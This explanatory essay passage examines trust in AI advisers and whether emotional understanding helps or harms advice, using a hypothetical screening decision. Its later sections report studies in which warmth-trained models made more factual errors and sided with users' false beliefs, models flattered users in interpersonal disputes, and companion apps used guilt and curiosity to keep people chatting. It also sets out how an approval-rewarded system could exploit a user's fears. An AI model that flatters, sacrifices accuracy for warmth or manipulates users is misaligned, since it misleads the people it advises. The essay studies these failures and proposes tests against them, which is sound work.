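None of them rules out a machine that correctly predicts and explains the woman's fear. The case against the machine knowing what her fear is like is much stronger, at least if it feels nothing. Whether it could care about her is harder to judge because people disagree about what caring is. Drives like those Byrnes proposes might provide it without human feelings if caring is a lasting disposition to act for her good, but they might not if caring has to be felt. Until someone settles this, an AI adviser could truthfully tell her that it thinks she is afraid of the result, but it would have no good grounds to say it knows how she feels.

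## What makes people trust an adviser with their decisions

If the adviser tells the woman it thinks she is afraid of the result but recommends that she take the test anyway, she has to decide how much weight to give the advice. Most psychologists who study such decisions start from a model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995 to explain trust between people in organisations.

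### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do a particular thing. A patient who lets a surgeon operate is vulnerable in this sense. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe the model as a sequence. People first judge how trustworthy someone seems. That judgement leads to an attitude of trust, which may then lead to trusting behaviour, such as following advice. The first step depends on three qualities:

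- Ability: does this adviser know enough to help me with this?
- Benevolence: does it want what is good for me?
- Integrity: does it keep to principles I accept, such as telling the truth?

Emotional understanding could affect how people judge an adviser's ability, care and integrity. If a woman who needs a clinic dreads gossip, an adviser that works this out can suggest one in another town, so understanding her is part of its ability. She may also take being understood as a sign that the adviser cares about her, though this inference is weaker because confidence tricksters have to understand people too. Emotional understanding could raise or lower her view of the adviser's integrity. An adviser that raises an awkward fear may seem honest, while one that claims to know how she feels may seem to be pretending.

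In 1995, Daniel McAllister distinguished two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is confidence in someone's competence and reliability, and affective trust comes from an emotional bond and a sense that the other person cares. Researchers disagree about where benevolence belongs. Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, links it to affective trust, whereas *How do consumers perceive virtual agents with behavioral realism?* counts it as a source of cognitive trust, along with ability and integrity. A patient can conclude from a doctor's record that the doctor puts patients first, without feeling any bond. A questionnaire that counts this conclusion as affective trust will make emotion look more important than one that counts it as cognitive trust.

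### Relying on a machine and trusting one

Many philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. Their argument has three steps:

1. Trusting someone means expecting them to act out of goodwill or because they recognise a commitment. Relying on something only means expecting it to perform.
2. AI systems have no goodwill and recognise no commitments.
3. Therefore, people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them.

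In 1986, the philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the first step with Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Likewise, if an AI adviser gives the woman bad advice, she has a reason to stop using it but, on this view, no reason to feel betrayed.

Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI systems as trustworthy agents even if the philosophers are right. They cite research in which participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI system, but not the moon or a number. This is evidence about how people talk, and doesn't refute the philosophers' argument. It is also only weak evidence that people expect goodwill from AI, since someone can say "I trust this ladder" without expecting goodwill from the ladder.

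If people expect goodwill from a system that has none, their trust is misplaced even when the advice is good. Everett and colleagues also report a concern that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility from its developers to the system. The woman could still trust the clinic or company that provides the adviser, because the people there can make commitments to her and keep or break them.

### Competence and care at different stakes

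Su tested whether competence or care matters more when people decide whether to follow AI advice. 227 US adults read about Anna, who had either received a security alert about her online account or noticed a change in how many bus passengers wore masks. Half read a high-stakes version. Everyone then read a chatbot's reply to Anna, in either a precise or a supportive style, and rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how likely they would be to follow its advice in her place.

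The table shows how much the stated likelihood of following the advice rose, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point of one kind of trust when the other kind stayed the same.

| Kind of trust | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (competence and reliability) | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Affective (care and support) | 0.29 | −0.06 |

Affective trust predicted whether people followed the advice only at low risk. At high risk, the estimate (−0.06) was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cognitive trust predicted it at both levels, and the difference between the two estimates (0.46 and 0.73) could be due to chance. Su concludes that people rely more on competence when the stakes feel higher.

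That is plausible, but Anna was a student in the low-risk stories and in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk ones, so her age may explain part of the difference. Su also varied only the style of the reply and measured trust, so the numbers in the table are correlations. The style had small effects. The supportive reply raised affective trust by 0.36 points, and the precise one raised cognitive trust by 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

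In a study in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu showed 322 Chinese emergency officials AI recommendations that either did or didn't fit the way officials reason, and either did or didn't express empathy. A good fit made officials much more willing to adopt the recommendation. Empathy had a separate, weaker effect.

Zhong and Xu explain that officials may have to answer for a decision in a crisis, and advice based on reasoning like their own gives them a justification they can defend. The woman faces no inquiry if she skips a test, so this motive probably matters less to her. It may still matter somewhat if she expects her family to ask about her choice.

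*Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In the first, 301 people in relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a safer and a riskier fund. Their partner or an AI adviser then recommended switching to the other fund. Participants were more willing to switch when the advice came from their partner, and affective trust explained this difference better than cognitive trust did.

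In the second experiment, some of the 298 participants received the AI's advice under the name "Alex". They were about as willing to follow Alex as others were to follow their partner, and more willing than those whose AI had no name. With roughly 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between Alex and the partner. Still, a name is no evidence that an adviser understands or cares about the people it advises, so affective trust can evidently rise for no good reason.

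The last two experiments, with 445 and 376 people, added a partner who had used AI to prepare the advice. People followed this partner as readily as one who hadn't used AI, and they followed both more readily than an AI alone. Similarly, a woman might accept a machine's reasoning about screening more easily from a nurse who had consulted it than from the machine itself.

These results don't necessarily contradict Su's, because the comparisons differ. A partner and an AI differ greatly in how much they seem to care, so care can explain much of the preference for one over the other. Su's participants all rated a chatbot, and relationships accounted for much less of the variation in their ratings of care. A partner may also share the gains and losses from an investment, which is a good reason to believe the advice is sincere.

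The type of system also matters. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in every category of AI, but less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. Screening involves both a serious medical risk and a private fear, so these experiments don't clearly predict whether competence or care would matter more to the woman.

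### Feelings about the adviser

People's feelings about an AI system also affect how much they trust it. For *Do emotions matter in AI?*, Babiker, Almourad and colleagues surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 in Arab Gulf countries. Participants read four scenarios that varied the AI's autonomy (low or high) and how critical its task was. They rated how risky the system seemed, how they felt about it and how much they trusted it.

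The researchers used mediation analysis, which splits the link between risk and trust into two parts:

c = c′ + a × b

Here c is the total effect of perceived risk on trust, a is the effect of risk on feelings, b is the effect of feelings on trust, and c′ is the effect of risk on trust that does not pass through feelings. Suppose each extra point of risk makes feelings 0.5 points less positive, and each point of feeling adds 0.6 points to trust. Then each extra point of risk lowers trust by 0.3 points through feelings. If c′ is too small to detect, researchers call the mediation full.

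Feelings accounted for the whole link between perceived risk and lower trust only among UK participants in the scenario with low autonomy and a less critical task. They accounted for part of it in the other three UK scenarios and in all four for the Gulf participants. So in more serious cases, perceived risk was linked to lower trust even apart from how people felt. But participants gave all their ratings in one survey, so distrust may have caused the bad feelings. The study also didn't test whether an AI system that understands emotions would earn more trust, because it measured how people felt about the system itself.

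People can also find an AI system much more empathetic without trusting it more. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 people at a university in Singapore chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes a day over five days, and keep a journal for another five. Ratings of AI's empathy averaged 67.8 out of 100 after the chats and 51.6 after the journal, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Trust was almost the same, at 3.30 and 3.25 out of 5 (0.08 standard deviations).

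The trust questions partly explain this. One asked whether people could count on the AI to be correct all the time, and friendly conversation gives little evidence about that. McAllister's distinction would predict the result, since the chats gave people a reason to revise their view of the AI's warmth but not of its competence.

### Rating AI empathy highly and choosing a person

People do not always choose the source they find more empathetic, so seeming to understand them is not enough. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports the four studies behind the findings that Penn State publicised. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and received a reply that really came from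 that source. In the fourth, they described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, knowing that they would later receive replies to two of them.

The last column shows how much higher people rated the AI replies on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
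| 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| 195 students | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| 148 adults, own situations | Strangers online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for people was consistent but mild, and about a quarter of the adults in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. Cameron said in Penn State's interview that people who use AI more often don't seem more willing to choose its empathy.

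People rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so every AI reply went to someone who wanted one for that situation. This may have raised the AI's scores, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Wenger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that assigned replies at random and also found higher ratings for AI. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* by Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), observers preferred AI replies to those of crisis responders even when they knew which replies came from AI.

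One explanation for the preference is that human empathy takes effort, which shows the recipient that they matter. The more effort people saw in a reply, the more empathetic they found it, and in the second and third studies this link was stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person.

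Another explanation is that people want someone to share their feelings, and they don't believe a machine can. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, by Rubin and colleagues, people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when they believed a human had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. According to ScienceBlog, the gap largely disappeared when the AI expressed only an understanding of the person's emotions. Many people chose to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI one at once.

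This is encouraging for an adviser with emotional cognition, which needs to work out what the woman fears but doesn't need to claim that it feels anything. It could tell her, "You may be more worried about the neighbours than about the test", without losing much of her trust for being a machine.

People may find some things easier to confess to a machine. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes research in which people were willing to share information with a financial adviser when they needed money for a medical emergency, but less willing when they had spent it frivolously. Someone who tells an expert about an embarrassing mistake risks lowering the expert's opinion of their character. A woman who fears that she caught a disease from her husband might tell a chatbot before she told a nurse who knows them both.

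All of this is more about comfort than advice. Someone who wants a friend's sympathy after a bad diagnosis may still want a machine's advice on treatment.

### Trust in words and in behaviour

Most of these experiments asked people what they would do. To measure how far people actually follow advice, researchers often ask for an estimate before and after it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

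Suppose the woman first rates the value of going to the clinic at 20 out of 100. The adviser says 60, and she changes her rating to 30. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her rating and the adviser's, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

People often change their judgements more in response to advice from a human expert than from an AI, though not always. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a study in which people moved further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's, in both health care and finance. The gap was larger in health care because people gave the human expert more weight there than in finance, while giving the AI about the same weight in both.

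People can rely on an adviser more or less than their stated trust suggests. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted an AI system but didn't use it, perhaps because the technology made them anxious or the risk seemed high. They also cite a study across several cultures in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. Someone might say they would never let a chatbot influence a medical decision, then do what it suggested.

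The content of advice can matter more than its source. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of health advice in which people found nurses more credible than AI, but how intuitive the advice seemed often made a bigger difference. If the woman already thinks staying at home is sensible, she may find an adviser who agrees with her more credible, whether or not the adviser has understood her.

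### Varying the understanding as well as the tone

Most experiments change an adviser's wording, label or name, and few vary how well it understands the person it advises. Su's supportive chatbot asked Anna whether she was mainly worried that someone had got into her account, unsure whether the alert was real, or trying to decide what to do first. This was a good way to find out what she feared, but the chatbot gave its advice in the same message, before she could answer.

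Zhang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, built two versions of a system that predicts from phone and wearable data whether a cannabis user is intoxicated, and explains its prediction to a clinician or researcher. Both versions made the same predictions, but the empathic one also estimated from the user's face and typed words how pleasant and intense their feelings were, and adjusted the tone and complexity of its explanations. Thirty-three people tried both and rated the empathic version clearer and more trustworthy.

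This system responded to real signals from its users, but it recognised emotions without working out their causes. For example, it could detect that someone was frustrated without knowing which part of the explanation had confused them. The empathic version also used a language model with extra training on counselling conversations, while the basic one used standard GPT-4. The higher ratings could therefore have come from better counselling language rather than the emotion sensing. Only four of the participants were clinicians or other medical experts.

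In *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI* (2026), a letter about the study, Sorin and Klang object that higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. Empathy may make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. They cite a review in which 11 of 12 studies of empathy in language models relied on subjective assessments. In their *Authors' Reply* (2026), Bae, Zhang and colleagues accept that they measured perceived trust and didn't test whether people made better decisions. They can't tell whether the empathic version helped people understand the explanations or merely persuaded them.

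Sorin and Klang propose an experiment that could show whether empathetic language improves people's understanding of advice or only persuades them to follow it. People would make a judgement, receive correct or incorrect advice in either empathetic or neutral language, and then judge again. If empathy improves understanding, it should help people accept the correct advice and reject the incorrect advice. If it only persuades, they should accept more of both.

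To test emotional cognition, researchers would also have to vary whether the adviser is right about the person. Two advisers could use equally warm language and give a woman the same facts about screening, but one would correctly identify her fear of gossip while the other wrongly assumed she feared pain. If she trusted both equally, her trust would be more likely to come from the warm tone than from being understood.

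## How emotional understanding can improve or damage advice

Suppose the adviser has worked out that the woman fears gossip, and she confirms it. This helps her only if it leads to better advice than the leaflet the clinic sends to everyone. It could also lead to worse advice, because an adviser that knows what she fears also has a good idea of what she would like to hear.

### From a fear to a piece of advice

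An adviser first has to judge whether someone wants advice. *When Support Escalates Distress* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied 178,800 Reddit posts and found that people venting write differently from people seeking advice, so a model could learn to tell them apart. If the woman only wants to complain about the clinic's letters, she won't welcome a list of appointment times.

If she does want advice, what keeps her away should affect which fact comes first and what the adviser suggests.

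| What keeps her away | Fact to offer first | Practical suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | What the test involves and how long it lasts | A home kit, or an agreement that she can stop at any point |
| The result | How often an abnormal result turns out not to be cancer | Decide in advance who will tell her the result, and how |
| Gossip | Who can see her records | A clinic in another town |
| Nothing, because she has weighed it up | What the test can find and what it can miss | Accept her decision and stop asking |

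The order of the facts matters because a frightened reader may stop reading early, but her fear shouldn't affect which facts she is given. A woman who dreads a test result still needs to know that tests raise false alarms, even if this makes her less willing to be tested. An adviser that left this out to get her to the clinic would be making the decision for her.

Whether an adviser should question a person's fear depends on whether the danger is real and whether the person would rather be rid of the fear. For example, if a patient has made only one visit, and the nurse hurt her and ignored her complaints, the adviser shouldn't try to talk her out of her fear.

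Some answers mean the adviser should refer her to someone else. If she mentions a lump, she needs to see a doctor soon rather than book a routine screening appointment. If she is afraid of what her husband would do, she may need someone who can protect her. People sometimes mention such things only in passing, and an adviser that pays attention to what worries them is more likely to notice.

### Practical help and kind words

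*AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes five studies by researchers at the universities of Manchester and Durham. The researchers compared supportive messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages written by people, about everyday problems such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. They didn't tell the 1,233 participants who had written each message. Participants found the models' messages more supportive than people's when the problem involved anger or fear, but the two worked equally well for sadness.

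Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a clear next step, made messages more helpful whether a person or a model wrote them. Adding or removing sentences like "I totally understand why you feel sad" made no difference to how helpful the messages were, so acknowledging feelings probably doesn't explain why the models did better.

The result on validation is less certain than the one on suggestions. An earlier version of the research, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, tested validation on only 196 people, too few to rule out a small effect. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) had 1,208 people recall an event at work and then get help seeing it differently. A chatbot that expressed empathy scored better than one that gave only facts, 3.8 to 3.45, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Participants also thought the empathetic chatbot was more expert. Li and Shih argue that help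 with seeing an event differently is less effective when people know they are talking to a machine, so validation may matter more in that case.

These studies support giving practical suggestions, but they provide little evidence on whether an adviser needs emotional cognition to choose them. A breathing technique suits almost anyone who is angry or afraid, whereas a clinic in another town helps the woman only if she fears gossip. The Manchester and Durham researchers also measured how people felt after a message, and someone can feel calmer without making a better decision.

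### What people do after the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among those with very severe problems, 62% said they had.

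GPT-4o had access to some participants' personal details, questionnaire answers and what they had written about the problem. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The number of suggestions in each conversation didn't differ, so the suggestions may have suited people better or only seemed more relevant.

Two to three weeks later, the well-being of people who followed the advice was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. The figures for following advice also need some caution, because they were self-reported and 59.5% of the hobbies group said they had followed advice too. Some of that advice was probably easy to follow, such as trying a new recipe.

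Advice seems to have less effect when researchers observe the decision and real money is involved. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed their decisions. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave 400 people an AI recommendation on how to invest a pension. Adding a rationale from a GPT model made no clear difference to how closely they followed the recommendation.

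None of these trials involved screening, and none tested whether understanding someone's fear leads to a better decision.

### Warmer models, more mistakes

The evidence of harm is more direct. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

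The researchers tested each model before and after this training on questions with clear right answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the model and the task. The table shows how much the error rate rose on average after the training.

| Task | What it tests | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
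| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Across the tasks, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed anger or happiness instead, the gap did not clearly change. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

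The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of a claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, while a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response". The equivalent for the woman would be a gentle reply that half agrees when she writes, in tears, that the test itself causes cancer.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference. The researchers also trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better.

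All five models date from 2024, and large companies use more elaborate training, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to keep using simple methods like those in the study.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy in personal advice is harder to detect, because there is often no agreed right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

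Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of sycophantic replies. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Each cell compares people who got the sycophantic reply with those who did not.

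| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers the first and third experiments, participants rated it 6% to 8% higher for competence and reliability and 6% to 9% higher for morality, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical AI that way.

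The live chat is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one, and people might trust a balanced chatbot as much as a flattering one. The experiments with imagined disputes have less of this problem because the critical reply followed a real forum member's arguments.

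### Using a fear to please or steer

A flattering adviser doesn't need to know much about a person, but knowing more can make it worse. Suppose developers reward a system for users' approval. It then picks the reply with the highest expected approval:

r* = argmax_r E[approval | r, M]

Here, r is a possible reply and M is the system's model of the user, including her fears. The formula has no term for what is good for her. Improving M lets the system better predict what she will like, which helps her only to the extent that she likes what is good for her.

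A system might choose between two replies to the woman by predicting which one she will approve of more. One reply tells her that skipping the test is fine, and the other explains what happens after an abnormal result. To use illustrative numbers, a system with no information about her fears might predict approval of 0.60 for the first reply and 0.65 for the second, and send the explanation. A system that has information about her dread of the result might predict 0.90 and 0.50, and tell her that skipping the test is fine. The second system models her fears more accurately but gives her worse advice. If it were rewarded for how well she understands her options, the same information would help it explain an abnormal result gently.

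Developers use user approval to train models. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies optimise models for users' immediate satisfaction and have little reason to discourage flattery that brings people back. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy, so a company can also reverse a change when the problem becomes obvious.

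Companion apps show what can happen when the reward is a user's time. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly with a companion and then says goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and counted the replies that used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
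| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted that they would miss something. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time, but we can't tell from one app which of these differences mattered.

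De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. All five manipulative farewells kept people longer than the ordinary one. Curiosity kept people reading after the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to write back after all five, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed longer.

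Every participant in a group got the same line, so these tactics worked without any understanding of the individual. A system that knew which worry would sway each person could probably be more effective, although De Freitas and colleagues didn't test this. It could tell one woman that her children would never forgive her and another that her neighbours were already talking. The danger isn't limited to apps that want people to stay online, because a clinic paid for each test would also have a motive to use such lines.

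### Separating tone from understanding

None of these studies trained a model to work out why someone feels as they do, so the harm might come entirely from warmth and flattery. If so, an adviser could understand the woman's fear and still answer her plainly.

The controls partly support this. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote both the flattering and the critical replies in two styles, warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or on their willingness to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their behaviour did. A reply's warmth is therefore separate from whether it flatters.

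A model can also sound empathic with very little understanding of the person. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues) compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people. The models' replies closely followed a template of tactics such as paraphrasing and validating feelings. People like the template, so high ratings for empathy don't show that a model understands anything about the person.

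But training a model to be warmer may also make it less accurate, even though a written reply can be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the style of the training replies, and the models still became less accurate. They suggest that the models may have learned from human writing that warm people avoid contradicting others. When the researchers instructed three models to be warm without training them, accuracy also tended to fall, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. Adding Claude's "loving" vector, also without training, made it more sycophantic.

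Training a model to understand emotions could also have side effects. EmoLLM, for example, became less accurate in medical conversations when it learned to reason about appraisals, but its accuracy recovered once training rewarded that too. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar remedy, rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They also propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They have not tested either remedy.

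Tone and understanding can in principle be separated, and a developer who wants one without the side effects of the other has to test for those effects.

### Conditions for safe use

The woman should be able to see and correct what the adviser assumes about her motives. It could write, "I'm assuming you're mainly worried about people finding out. Is that right?" If she says no, it should stop basing its advice on that guess, even if the guess still seems likely. A hidden guess is more dangerous because she can't object to it. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, only 4.1% of those who kept chatting after the "one more thing" message objected to it, so we can't rely on people to notice when a chatbot is steering them.

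The adviser should also use her fears only to help her make her own decision. If she fears gossip, it could suggest a clinic in another town, but it should not use that fear as a threat by warning her that the neighbours will gossip more if she gets ill. Developers could test for this by having simulated women with different fears ask the same medical question. The order of the facts and the practical suggestions may differ, but the stated risks should be identical. Developers could also check whether the adviser would give her the same reason for its advice if she asked why it had mentioned her fear.

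This is difficult to achieve if the developer rewards the system for approval or time spent chatting. A better measure, though slower and more expensive, would be to ask her some weeks later whether she understood her options and still agrees with her decision. Attendance alone would be a poor measure, because a system could raise it by frightening people.

Finally, developers should measure accuracy with distressed users. They can easily copy the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used, which compare error rates when a factual question is asked alone, with a sentence expressing sadness, and then with a false belief added. The warm models passed standard tests, which leave out the sadness and the false belief. Screening for dangerous replies isn't enough either, because a reply can pass the screening and still wrongly agree with a frightened person. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a safety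 filter and a later manual review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages, but they didn't screen for this kind of agreement.

Developers' published aims have tended to put warmth first. Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's aim, in its February 2025 model specification, of making models "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic's aim, in a 2024 article, of a "warm relationship" with users. Both aims are compatible with accuracy, but a company could also meet them with a model that makes more mistakes when the user is sad. A more useful standard would limit how much the error rate may rise when a user is distressed, and require the result for each model to be published.
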